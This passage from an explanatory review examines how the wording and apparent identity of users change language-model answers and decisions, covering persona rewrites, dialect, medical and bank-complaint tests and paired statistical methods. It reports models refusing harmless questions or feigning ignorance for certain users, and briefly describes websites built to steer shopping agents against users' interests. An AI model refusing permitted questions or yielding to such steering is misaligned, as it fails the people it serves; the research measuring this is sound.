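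Steadiness was much more strongly related to capability in another agent test, *CAVEAT* (2026), in which agents shopped on websites designed to steer them away from the best product for the user. At low reasoning effort, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never or almost never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. At high effort, Sol bought it 90.0% of the time. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, bought it 11.7% and 0% of the time at low effort.

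### How tests with the opposite result differ

The results disagree partly because the studies measure drops in different units. In BenchDrift, stronger models lost more percentage points because they had more right answers to lose. Cao and colleagues found that larger models' scores varied more in points but less relative to their average. AgentPerturb uses relative drops, which remove most of the advantage weak models get from having fewer right answers to lose.

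The tests also reward different behavior. An agent in *CAVEAT* does well if it keeps to the user's goal despite pressure from a website. In the careless-student experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost accuracy because the prompt asked for poor work. Better instruction-following could produce both results, since in each case the model does what the user asked.

Neither difference explains the results of *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), which had models predict what short programs would do. GPT-5.2 was 99.12% accurate on the original inputs, but its accuracy fell more than any other model's when the researchers changed them. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model, did 17% better than GPT-5.2 on the changed inputs. GPT-5.2 had more accuracy to lose, but that cannot explain why it ended up behind. However, a program's output can change with its input, so this tests whether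 a model can work out a new answer, not whether it gives the same answer to a reworded question.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watched a robot at work and scored how well it had followed an instruction. The researchers counted how often a paraphrase of the instruction moved the score across the line between failure and success. Scores from larger Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models tended to cross that line more often, as did scores from models with reasoning turned on. The steadier models were generally also better at picking out the robot's more successful attempts, so they were probably not steadier just because they gave every attempt a similar score. This is good evidence that larger models are not always more robust.

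Difficulty may matter as much as the type of task. A model is most likely to change its answer on questions it gets right only some of the time, and a more capable model also has such questions, though they are harder. In *ProSA*, Zhuo and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate five models' replies to reworded requests on a scale from 0 to 1. On a set of mostly simple requests, the ratings for two wordings of the same request differed by 0.01 to 0.04 on average. On a harder set, they differed by about 0.25, nearly as much as the average difference between replies from Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. Some of that may be noise in the ratings, since the researchers did not repeat identical requests to measure it. But if difficulty is the main cause, models will look steadier on any fixed benchmark as they master it, and may become unstable again on a harder one.

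## The same questions in different users' writing styles

Prompt sensitivity becomes a fairness issue when wording that lowers accuracy is more common in one group of people than in another. For example, people who write in a second language may get worse answers to the same questions, even though no one intended it.

Suppose a model loses $d_s$ points of accuracy when people write in style $s$, and let $\pi_{gs}$ be the share of group $g$'s messages in that style. The group's average loss is

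$$L_g = \sum_s \pi_{gs}\, d_s$$

If one writing style lowers a model's score by 10 points and the others have no effect, a group that uses that style in 60% of its messages loses 6 points on average, and a group that uses it in 20% loses 2. The groups end up 4 points apart even though the model treats messages in the same style alike, whichever group sent them.

An average over all users can hide such a gap. The table shows three ways to get an average drop of two points.

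| | One fifth of users | Everyone else | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses the same | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| One group bears the whole loss | 10 points | 0 points | 2 points |
| One group loses and the rest gain | 14 points | −1 point | 2 points |

Measuring the gap between groups also takes more data than measuring average accuracy. Suppose the smaller group gets 70% of its answers right and everyone else gets 80%. With 500 questions, 100 of them from the smaller group, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so this ten-point gap would be barely distinguishable from chance. Researchers can reduce this problem by having a language model rewrite every question in several styles, so that each simulated group asks the same questions.

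### Questions rewritten for 1,200 simulated users

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 100 short descriptions of people, such as a tour guide in Minnesota, with each of twelve attributes: three native languages, three education levels, three age groups and three categories of gender or sexual identity. This gave 1,200 personas, or simulated users.

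The language model Gemma 3 27B then rewrote three benchmarks in the style of each persona, with instructions to keep the key information and add nothing. The benchmarks were CoQA (questions about a passage), CosmosQA (common sense about everyday situations) and DS-1000 (data-science programming). Because any rewriting can damage a question, the researchers mainly compared the personas' versions with one that the same model had rewritten in standard American English, rather than with the original text.

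In one passage, a narrator gets meals from a Chinese neighbor and starts learning Chinese. The model under test had to name the first phrase the narrator learns, which is "thank you". A persona's version of the passage still contained this answer, but the model replied "ni hao" (hello), which the narrator already knew.

The researchers tested ten open-weight models with 1 to 109 billion parameters. A single model's scores differed by 8% to 35%, in relative terms, between the quarter of personas with the best results and the quarter with the worst. The paper's main text also gives average gaps of 20, 11 and 28 "percentage points" on the three benchmarks, but these are almost certainly relative too. Qwen3-32B, one of the models with clear effects, fell from 78% to 73% on CosmosQA and from 18% to 12% on DS-1000.

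Some gap between the best and worst personas would appear by chance, so agreement between models is better evidence of a real effect. On CoQA, personas that did badly with one model usually did badly with the others (an average correlation of 0.84). The correlation was 0.44 on DS-1000 and 0.07 on CosmosQA, where much of the gap could be due to chance or to quirks of individual models. However, all the models read the same rewritten text, so details lost in the rewriting could also explain some of the agreement.

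Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter for at least six models on all three benchmarks. Nine of them had less than a high-school education and four were elderly. On CoQA, the worst personas wrote at about an eighth-grade reading level, and the best between 11th and 12th grade. The standard-English baseline was at nearly 12th grade and the original, human-written passages were at about 9th, so the baseline was a good deal more formal than the originals.

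Larger models' scores did not always vary less across personas. On CoQA, the scores of the two largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, varied by more than 45%, while those of five smaller models varied less.

The best models mostly kept their lead. With the hardest personas, most of the ten models moved by only one or two places in the ranking, and a few moved by three or four. Large changes were unlikely because the models differed widely in ability. To see what could happen among closer competitors, Truong and colleagues placed the models' new scores on the public DS-1000 leaderboard. Depending on the personas, a model fell by up to 19 places or rose by up to 14. But they left every other model's score unchanged. If the other models had been tested with the same writing styles, their scores would have changed too, and the changes in rank would probably have been smaller.

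### Medical questions and prompting skill

In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences when they tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset in the styles of a person with low literacy, an everyday user and an educated person without medical training. For a fourth group, "prompt engineers", they kept the original question and put instructions to reason systematically in front of it.

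They also tested a remedy, in which a language model rewrites each prompt into a clearer, more structured form before GPT-5.4-mini sees it.

| Simulated user | Accuracy | Accuracy with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Low literacy | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| Everyday user | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Educated user | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| Prompt engineer | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Original question | 82.6% | not tested |

Accuracy rose slightly with each level of skill, but only the difference between low literacy and prompt engineering was statistically significant, at 1.0 point (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9). Jin and colleagues made ten such comparisons, so one borderline result is weak evidence. The prompt engineers' advantage may also come from the instructions to reason. The three groups that differed only in writing style scored within half a point of one another.

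To summarize the differences between groups, the researchers propose a prompt equity score. If $\mu$ is the average of the groups' accuracies and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, then

$$\text{PES} = 1 - \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

A score of 1 means equal accuracy for every group, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.9959. However, the score can be high even when one group does much worse. If four groups of equal size had 80% accuracy and a fifth had 70%, the average would be 78%, the standard deviation 4 points and the score 0.95. The lowest group's accuracy, or the largest gap between two groups, would show the difference more clearly.

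The remedy raised accuracy in every group and halved the largest gap, from 1.0 point to 0.5. Jin and colleagues emphasize that no difference between groups was significant afterward, but the new interval for that gap runs from 1.8 points in the prompt engineers' favor to 0.8 in the other direction, so the original gap is still well within it. The remedy also adds standard guidance on reasoning to each prompt, which could explain part of the improvement. In one example, it harmlessly changed "3 HIV medicines" to "three-drug antiretroviral regimen", but the researchers warn that rewriting could drop a relevant detail or change the meaning of an ambiguous request.

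### Earlier messages from a simulated user

Users also reveal things about themselves over the course of a conversation. In *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user exchanges messages with the model before asking a benchmark question, which keeps its original wording. The earlier messages vary in four ways:

- The user mentions a first language, which the program picks at random from 18, including Navajo, Korean and Quechua.
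- The user has a high or low level of education, shown by formal language or by simple words and short sentences.
- The user may mention having or lacking health insurance.
- The style is either assertive ("Straight to the point.") or tentative ("Sorry to bother you.").

The assertive and tentative styles are stand-ins for gender. The researchers think a model may have learned to associate these styles with gender, but they do not claim that men and women write this way.

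They tested GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral models on 100 questions from HealthBench, which covers medical advice, and 100 from StrongReject, which consists of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Besides the flip rate, they measured the share of right answers that became wrong:

$$\text{degradation rate} = P(\text{wrong after} \mid \text{right before})$$

Degradation rates ranged from 2.5% to 12.5% on StrongReject and exceeded 17% on HealthBench, and flip rates were higher still.

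Larger and more advanced models generally scored better with or without the earlier messages, and the GPT-5 models did better than the Gemini models. But even models whose overall score held up often got a considerable share of the questions they had first answered correctly wrong. In the Mistral family, the largest model was consistently less stable than the smaller ones.

Some of these changes would have happened without any simulated user, because the models' answers were partly random. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, regardless of its earlier answers. If it answers the same questions twice, on average 10% of its right answers will be wrong the second time and 18% of all its answers will flip between right and wrong, even though its expected accuracy stays the same. Kondrup and colleagues averaged their results over five runs, which makes the rates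 more precise but does not remove these random changes. They would have had to compare repeated runs of the original questions to measure how often answers changed by chance.

Extra text could also explain part of the effect. In a separate test, the researchers put irrelevant but on-topic information before the question, with nothing about the user, and degradation on HealthBench reached 27.2%. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the user's characteristics from that of a longer conversation, and they leave open whether some languages or styles do worse than others. The results therefore show that answers change after such conversations, but not that any particular group gets worse answers.

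The StrongReject results need even more caution, because a judge model that checked whether the altered prompts still set the same task approved only 35% of them, compared with 100% for HealthBench. The researchers think the low rate is partly due to the judge refusing harmful requests.

### Facts that users state about themselves

A more direct test is to have users introduce themselves. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) put a short first-person description of the user before factual questions whose answers do not depend on who is asking. Some descriptions suited the question, such as a trainee in biological rhythms asking about a pioneer of that field. Others were chosen at random from a large collection of personas. A system prompt told the models to be objective, accurate and clear.

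The largest effects across all six models were on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe. The last column shows the share of its original accuracy that each model lost with an unrelated description.

| Model | No description | Suitable description | Unrelated description | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.0% | 48.2% | 36.0% | 20% |
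| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 48.0% | 46.3% | 39.9% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% | 7% |

The accuracy of the newer and more advanced models generally changed less. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, an unrelated description lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy from 87.6% to 60.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 92.8% to 92.3%.

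Many of the failures were refusals or claims of ignorance. Of 2,000 examined cases in which an unrelated description of the user changed whether the answer was right, the model claimed not to know something in 868 and declined in 206 because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. When a user described as a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model refused, saying it couldn't help with illegal activities. In 35 cases the model took on the user's identity. When an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge, it replied that its own knowledge was focused on dentistry.

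These models clearly had the knowledge in many cases, so telling them to concentrate on the question should help. Akpinar and colleagues tested this by comparing Claude models with and without the system prompt. On the obscure questions of SimpleQA, unrelated descriptions changed Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy by 89% without the system prompt and 58% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the change fell from 22% to 0.3%. (These are relative changes.)

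The system prompt helped less with other user descriptions. Even with it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 31.5% to 16.0% for users who described themselves as skeptical and to 14.5% for those who described themselves as credulous. The model may have some reason to withhold an uncertain answer from a skeptic who demands primary sources, but not from a user who believes everything. The PubMedQA losses shown in the table also remained with the system prompt.

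Few people describe themselves before asking a trivia question, but an assistant with memory can supply stored facts about them. In the PersistBench experiments, such facts often affected answers to which they were irrelevant.

### Differences within and between groups

A group can be at a disadvantage because its members get unpredictable answers, or because their answers differ from everyone else's. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, propose a measure for each. Let $X$ be the wording that a member of group $g$ uses for task $t$, and $\hat Y$ the model's answer. The measures are

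$$\text{within-group sensitivity} = H(\hat Y \mid X, t, g)$$

$$\text{between-group divergence} = d\bigl(P(\hat Y \mid t, g),\; P(\hat Y \mid t, g')\bigr)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is zero when the answer is certain. The function $d$ is a distance between two groups' answer distributions and is zero when the distributions are the same.

As defined, the first formula misses much of what it is meant to measure. It gives the uncertainty that remains once the exact wording is known. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt would score zero, even if every new wording from the group changed its answer. To capture the effect of wording, one would measure how much knowing the wording reduces the uncertainty:

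$$I(\hat Y; X \mid t, g) = H(\hat Y \mid t, g) - H(\hat Y \mid X, t, g)$$

In the main experiment, OpenThinker2-7B, a small open model, predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Llama-2-13B first reworded each question as if a Black or white man or woman were asking it about someone else.

| Simulated asker | Accuracy | Within-group sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| White woman | 70% | 0.04 |
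| White man | 70% | 0.11 |
| Black woman | 60% | 0.28 |
| Black man | 75% | 0.09 |

The simulated Black women got the least accurate and least predictable answers, while the simulated Black men got the most accurate. Divergence was largest between these two groups, at 0.16. When the researchers took a majority vote over several rewordings of each prompt, the divergences fell to about 0.09 or less. In a second experiment, on open-ended text, the largest divergence fell from 0.28 to 0.22 when they removed signs of the asker's and subject's identity from the prompts.

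Less divergence does not always mean better service, because divergence is zero when all groups get the same wrong answer. When a question has a correct answer, evaluations also need to measure accuracy for each group.

The rewording is the experiment's main weakness. One prompt, supposedly from a Black woman, opens with "Hey girl" and uses "edumacation" for education. The results show how OpenThinker responds to another model's caricature, and real Black women might get quite different answers.

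### What simulated users cannot establish

Truong and colleagues similarly write that their personas do not represent how real demographic groups write. In the formula for a group's average loss, tests with simulated users can estimate $d_s$, the performance loss from a style, but not $\pi_{gs}$, how often a group uses that style. Estimating $\pi_{gs}$ for poorly educated people, for example, requires data on how they write, not text a language model generates to imitate them.

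Simulated users can also make differences look too small. GPT-5.5 had to keep every clinical fact when it rewrote the MedQA questions, so even the low-literacy user supplied a complete case history. A real patient might leave out a symptom or not know the name of a drug. That would change the information in the prompt as well as its style, and could have a much larger effect than the half-point difference between the three writing styles.

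*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used real writing tasks that people had given to chatbots in Chinese. A language model translated each task into English several times, at set levels of fluency on five scales: content, organization, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. Then 34 open-weight models answered 5,000 of these prompts, and a judge model rated the replies from 1 to 5.

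The models did not copy misspellings into their replies, but prompts with weaker vocabulary or organization got replies with the same weaknesses. A one-point improvement on a four-point fluency scale raised reply quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points, depending on the scale. These effects are small, but a user who is weak on several scales would lose more. A model produced the errors by imitating a Chinese speaker's English. The content scale also covers how fully a prompt develops its ideas, so some of the lower-scoring prompts may have given the models less information.

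*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people. Participants in four countries each completed four of 18 customer-service tasks, such as returning an order, by talking to an agent running on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 points, although only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

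To measure how well simulated users predicted these results, the researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty. If $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the success rates with human and simulated users at level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level, the error is

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,|h_i - s_i|$$

It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They took three tasks at each level of the simulated user's success, from never to always, so its average success rate was 50% by design. The average for speakers of Standard American English happened to be the same, while the average for speakers of African American Vernacular English was well below it.

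Simulated users also asked more questions than people did and were more polite. *MirrorBench* (2026) lists other common faults, including wordiness and drifting out of their role. Results also depend on which model simulates the user. On the full set of 115 tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This 9-point difference is almost as large as the gap between the two groups of real Americans.

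The simulated user in these tests had no assigned dialect, so the study does not show whether a simulated speaker of African American Vernacular English would have predicted that group's results better. It also does not show that dialect caused the gap between the real groups. Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but the groups could also have differed in how much they told the agent or how soon they gave up. Researchers could measure how much of the gap comes from dialect by changing only the dialect of the participants' own messages and comparing the agent's success rates.

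## The same facts in different words: testing for unfair decisions

Most tests of how users' writing styles affect a model marked its answers as right or wrong. Companies also use models for decisions about people, such as whether a customer gets a refund, and these often have no agreed right answer. A researcher can still check whether two accounts of the same facts lead to the same decision. If they don't, the model may have either of two faults that are easy to confuse. It may favor one group's way of writing, or it may react unpredictably to any change of wording, whoever the writer is.

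### Bank complaints in 36 styles

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested three systems on US consumers' complaints about financial companies. The options were no action, a non-monetary remedy such as correcting a record, and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each named one option, while the third system, Jev, gave a probability for each option.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini also rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep all the facts. The styles covered every combination of two age groups, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. The main results come from 1,000 complaints, which produced 72,000 rewrites. Each GPT model judged its own rewrites, and Jev judged both sets.

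Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people got slightly more generous remedies. The largest gap between groups in the share of complaints awarded money, in any system, was 0.47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.83), for education in GPT-4o-mini. That model awarded money in only 8.6% of cases, so complaints in the less educated style received about 5% fewer payments.

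Decisions about the same complaint differed much more often. Priest set a cutoff for Jev at which it awarded money as often as each GPT model did.

| System | Money awarded | Two versions of a complaint got different decisions about money | Complaints with mixed decisions across the 36 styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4% | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% |

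The gap, like a drop in accuracy, is a net figure, so it can be small even when decisions often differ. If 21 of 1,000 complaints win money only in style A and 17 win only in style B, the decisions differ on 3.8% of complaints, but the gap is 0.4 percentage points.

### How noise can look like discrimination

Priest measured how far Jev's probabilities moved under several kinds of change. The distance in the table is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

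| What Jev received | Average distance |
|---|---|
| The same text twice | 0.021 |
| The same text with the options in reverse order | 0.058 |
| Two rewrites in the style of the same persona | 0.091 |
| Two rewrites in the styles of different personas | 0.092 |

Nearly all of the movement in Jev's answer came from rewording, since its answers to two rewrites for the same persona were almost as far apart as its answers to rewrites for different personas. A simpler study might have left out the same-persona rewrites. It would have found only that changing the persona moved the answer more than four times as far as repetition did, which looks like discrimination.

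A fuller analysis divided the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money to the same complaint. Persona effects that appeared with both rewriting models made up about 1.6% of it. About 47% came from which model had written the rewrite, and 12% from option order and random variation between runs. The other 39% was mostly the wording of individual rewrites, but it could include persona effects that appeared with only one rewriting model, so personas could account for more than 1.6% in total. The 1.6% estimate applies only to Jev.

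Each rewriting model wrote all 36 styles, so its habits shifted them together, and the large difference between the models did not distort Priest's group comparisons. Such habits could easily distort a study that compared people's original complaints with a model's imitation of poorer complainants, because every change the model habitually makes when rewriting would be counted as an effect of poverty.

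Some of the instability could also come from rewrites that changed the facts. Two other language models compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of them for a change that could affect the remedy and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, but they seldom flagged the same ones. When Priest removed every rewrite that either model had flagged, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on those complaints fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%. Unless both models missed many such changes, changed facts explain little of the instability.

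Some of GPT-4o-mini's disagreements would have occurred without any rewording. When Priest gave it the same texts again two days later, it chose a different remedy for 2.8% of them. That figure covers all three remedies, so it can't be subtracted directly from the 3.8% for decisions about money.

### Why an arbitrary decision still matters

The figures for GPT-4o-mini imply that if one version of a complaint wins money, another version has about a 22% chance of winning nothing (half of 3.8%, divided by 8.6%). For GPT-5-mini the chance is about 28%. A real complainant sends only one version, so they never learn what another would have won.

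If the facts determine what the bank owes, at least one of two conflicting decisions must be wrong. A customer who is wrongly refused a $200 refund loses $200 whether the model disfavored a group or reacted to a stray phrase. Priest also cites Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that arbitrary decisions are a distinct moral problem, especially when one system makes them on a large scale. Human assessors may well be just as inconsistent, but the study did not test any.

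Group gaps and arbitrary decisions also need different remedies. Rewriting every complaint in a plain, polite style before the decision reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%. The same rewriting reversed Jev's age and education gaps, so complaints in younger and less educated styles did better. It did not make either system's decisions measurably more consistent, probably because a standardized complaint is itself another rewording.

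### Judging call-center workers

Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) reached a more worrying conclusion about a similar use of models in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. They had 18 models judge 3,000 real call transcripts by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker had acknowledged the customer's concern. They then changed the worker's name, added religious or cultural expressions, altered the tone, or put background information before the transcript.

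These changes reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of answers on average, depending on the model. A name suggesting a different ethnicity reversed 6.0% of answers, while a name together with cultural expressions reversed 9.7%. Notes from the worker's earlier coaching reversed 16.4%.

The researchers also ran unchanged transcripts repeatedly to measure each model's noise floor.

| Model | Answers reversed by a change | Answers reversed by repetition |
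|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.9% | 9.0% |

The last column shows that most of DeepSeek-R1's reversals could be random, while none of Claude 3.5 Haiku's appear to be. Without that column, the two models would look equally biased.

The excess over repetition shows that the changes affected the answers, but it doesn't establish the fairness violations that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues infer from it. Jev would fail the same test, because changing the persona moved its probabilities much more than repetition did. The test lacks a comparison with a change that keeps the group the same, such as replacing one typical white American name with another. The reversal rate also ignores direction, so it would be the same whether every reversal hurt one group or the reversals canceled out.

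The result for coaching notes is the most convincing because the transcript stayed the same. Extra text alone is unlikely to explain it, since details about the customer or the worker's past scores also came before the transcript but reversed only 9% to 10% of answers. A note that a worker needs more empathy apparently made models more likely to find the same fault in a new call, or at least to judge that call differently.

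### Advice for students who write differently

An open-ended answer can change in more ways than a yes or no. *Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs* tested requests for advice on graduate schools, using ten student profiles with fixed grades, test scores and experience. The researchers varied the complexity of the writing, from a style for young schoolchildren to a highly formal one, and added typing errors and confused words such as "could of". GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Mistral Small answered every prompt three times.

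Answers to the most formal prompts named about 1.3 fewer schools and were 24 words longer than answers to the simplest prompts. A judge model that saw only the answers rated those to the most formal prompts 0.43 points less specific on a five-point scale. Typing errors and confused words made the answers shorter and slightly more encouraging, but did not affect the number of schools named or how specific the advice was.

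The loss of schools appears only when the researchers estimate the effect of formality at a fixed prompt length. The most formal prompts were about 40% longer than the others, and without this adjustment, formal prompts got slightly more schools. The adjusted figure better isolates the effect of formality, but people who write formally may also write more, so the unadjusted figure could be closer to what they would experience. GPT-5.4 Mini showed no loss of schools even after the adjustment.

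Claude Sonnet wrote the versions at every level of complexity, so the effect of formality can't be separated from the particular way Sonnet writes formal requests. This matters because the choice of rewriting model affected Jev so much. The statistical analysis also treated more than 17,000 answers as separate evidence, although they concerned only ten students, which may make the result look more certain than it is for other students.

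### Why the three conclusions differ

The studies measured different things. Priest looked for a consistent advantage for one group over another, beyond what rewording alone would produce. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues counted any reversals beyond those that repetition alone would produce. The advice study estimated an average trend as writing became more formal. The same system could therefore show a negligible group gap, many reversals and a clear trend in the number of schools.

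The tasks also differed in how easily an answer could change. Priest's prompt stated that only about 3% of complaints normally lead to payment, so most complaints were probably very unlikely to win money, whatever their style. The call-center questions had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so more cases may have been close to the boundary between the two. A list of schools has no such boundary, and a small shift in the model's preferences can add or remove a school.

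### Do stronger models react more to who is asking?

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, studied product recommendations, where a different answer for a different user may be what the user needs. They put one of ten self-descriptions, such as the founder of a small US company, in front of questions like "best CRM software". They ran each combination ten times and compared the sets of recommended brands. Their measure of overlap is the number of brands in both sets divided by the number in either:

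$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

| Model | Overlap, same persona | Overlap, different personas | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, low effort | 0.467 | 0.346 | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 0.505 | 0.343 | 0.16 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.424 | 0.222 | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.26 |

Even with the same persona, two sets of runs had only about half their brands in common, so the repeated runs were essential. The persona effect was larger than this random variation in every case. It was strongest for mid-market brands, while the leading brands usually stayed on the list.

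Jack and colleagues note that Sonnet, which they consider the stronger model, responded more to the persona than GPT-5.4-mini did. But Sonnet's interval overlaps that of GPT-5.4-mini at high effort, and Sonnet answered only four of the eight questions. The models also come from different companies. In the researchers' earlier work, Anthropic's models relied less on search results than OpenAI's did, and they hypothesize that this might leave more room for the persona to matter. They did not test a larger Claude model, such as Opus.

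The call-center study did compare models within a family. Amazon's largest Nova model reversed 6.9% of its answers, compared with about 10% to 11% for the three smaller ones. The two studies don't settle whether persona effects are larger in stronger models, and a good model should behave differently in each. A founder and a corporate executive may need different software, but a worker's name should not affect the model's judgment of whether the worker greeted a customer.

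### What a sound test needs

Every group needs the same questions or cases. Otherwise, one group's worse results may only mean that it had harder ones. Every rewriting model must also write versions for every group, and people should check that the rewrites kept the facts. In the call-center study, people found that 98% of the transcripts with added linguistic cues kept their meaning, as did at least 99.4% of the others. Priest's two checking models agreed too rarely to replace human checkers.

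One rewrite per group is not enough, because its wording may help or hurt for reasons unrelated to the group. Suppose each of $N$ questions has $R$ rewrites per group and the model answers each rewrite $K$ times. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the variance between rewrites for the same group and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance between runs of the same text. If these variations are independent and the group effect is the same for every question, the variance of the measured gap between two groups is

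$$\frac{2}{N}\left(\frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{RK}\right)$$

Repeating runs averages out only the variation between runs, while adding rewrites also averages out the variation between rewrites. If the variance between rewrites is three times the variance between runs, which is roughly the ratio in Jev's results, twelve rewrites run once each give about a ninth of the variance of one rewrite run twelve times. More rewrites from the same model don't remove that model's tendencies, so it is better to use several models or human writers.

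Tests still need some repeated runs of unchanged prompts to measure how much results vary by chance, as in the five-day experiment that ran each original prompt 20 times. They should also include changes that ought to affect the decision. Priest added a documented bank error to some complaints and rewrote others so that the problem was the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini's rate of awarding money differed by 91.5 points between these two versions, so the small gaps it showed between groups did not come from ignoring the complaints.

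The results should cover each group separately and show a range. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, provide an example of such ranges, though not by group. They tested open models with ten prompts, with the answer options in different orders, and with five repetitions that allowed random variation. For each model they report the lowest and highest accuracy and a consistency rate, which is the average share of answer pairs that agree:

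$$\text{consistency rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{pairs of matching answers to question } i}{\text{all pairs of answers to question } i}$$

On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, Yi-1.5 34B and Llama 3 70B had similar best scores, 71.1% and 72.4%, but their lowest scores were 60.6% and 68.8%. Comparing only the best scores would have missed this difference. The consistency rate should be reported alongside accuracy. Qwen2-7B, for example, was the most consistent model across repetitions of the multiple-choice tests despite its low accuracy.

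Nalbandyan and colleagues left one of the ten prompts out of their multiple-choice ranges because it sharply lowered every model's accuracy. Leaving it out avoids exaggerating the typical effect of wording, but a report on what users might experience should show the results for such a prompt separately.

The same kind of report would work for groups. Here is an invented example with several rewrites for each:

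| Group | Average accuracy | Range across rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% to 82% |
| B | 77% | 72% to 81% |

A study with one rewrite per group could have found group B anywhere from 3 points ahead to 10 points behind.

Naming the worst group is useful, but with many groups, one will score badly by chance. If 36 groups are equally well served and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the best and worst scores will differ by about 4 points on average. Researchers should therefore test the apparent worst group again on new questions. Priest took a similar precaution by exploring 2,000 complaints, then testing the main predictions on 1,000 others.

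### A paired test

When two groups' versions contain the same questions, only the questions whose result changes tell us about the gap. Let $b$ be the number that go from right to wrong between the first version and the second, and $c$ the number that go from wrong to right. McNemar's test compares them:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If neither version is harder for the model, the two kinds of flip should be about equally common. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

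| | 1,000 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong ($b$) | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong to right ($c$) | 20 | 4 |
| Drop in accuracy | 3 points | 3 points |
| McNemar statistic | 900 ÷ 70 = 12.9 | 36 ÷ 14 = 2.6 |
| 95% interval for the drop | 1.4 to 4.6 points | −0.6 to 6.6 points |

The drop is the same, but only the larger test gives good evidence that it is real. The smaller test's interval includes a drop of more than 6 points, so it does not show that the groups are treated equally. With flips at these rates, a study would need about 600 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

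Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose accuracy fell from 80% to 77% on the 1,000 questions. If a researcher treated the two sets of answers as separate samples, the drop would be only about 1.6 standard errors, too little to rule out chance. In the paired comparison, the same drop is about 3.6 standard errors.

Random variation between runs flips some decisions in both directions, so it makes a real gap harder to detect but does not tend to create one.

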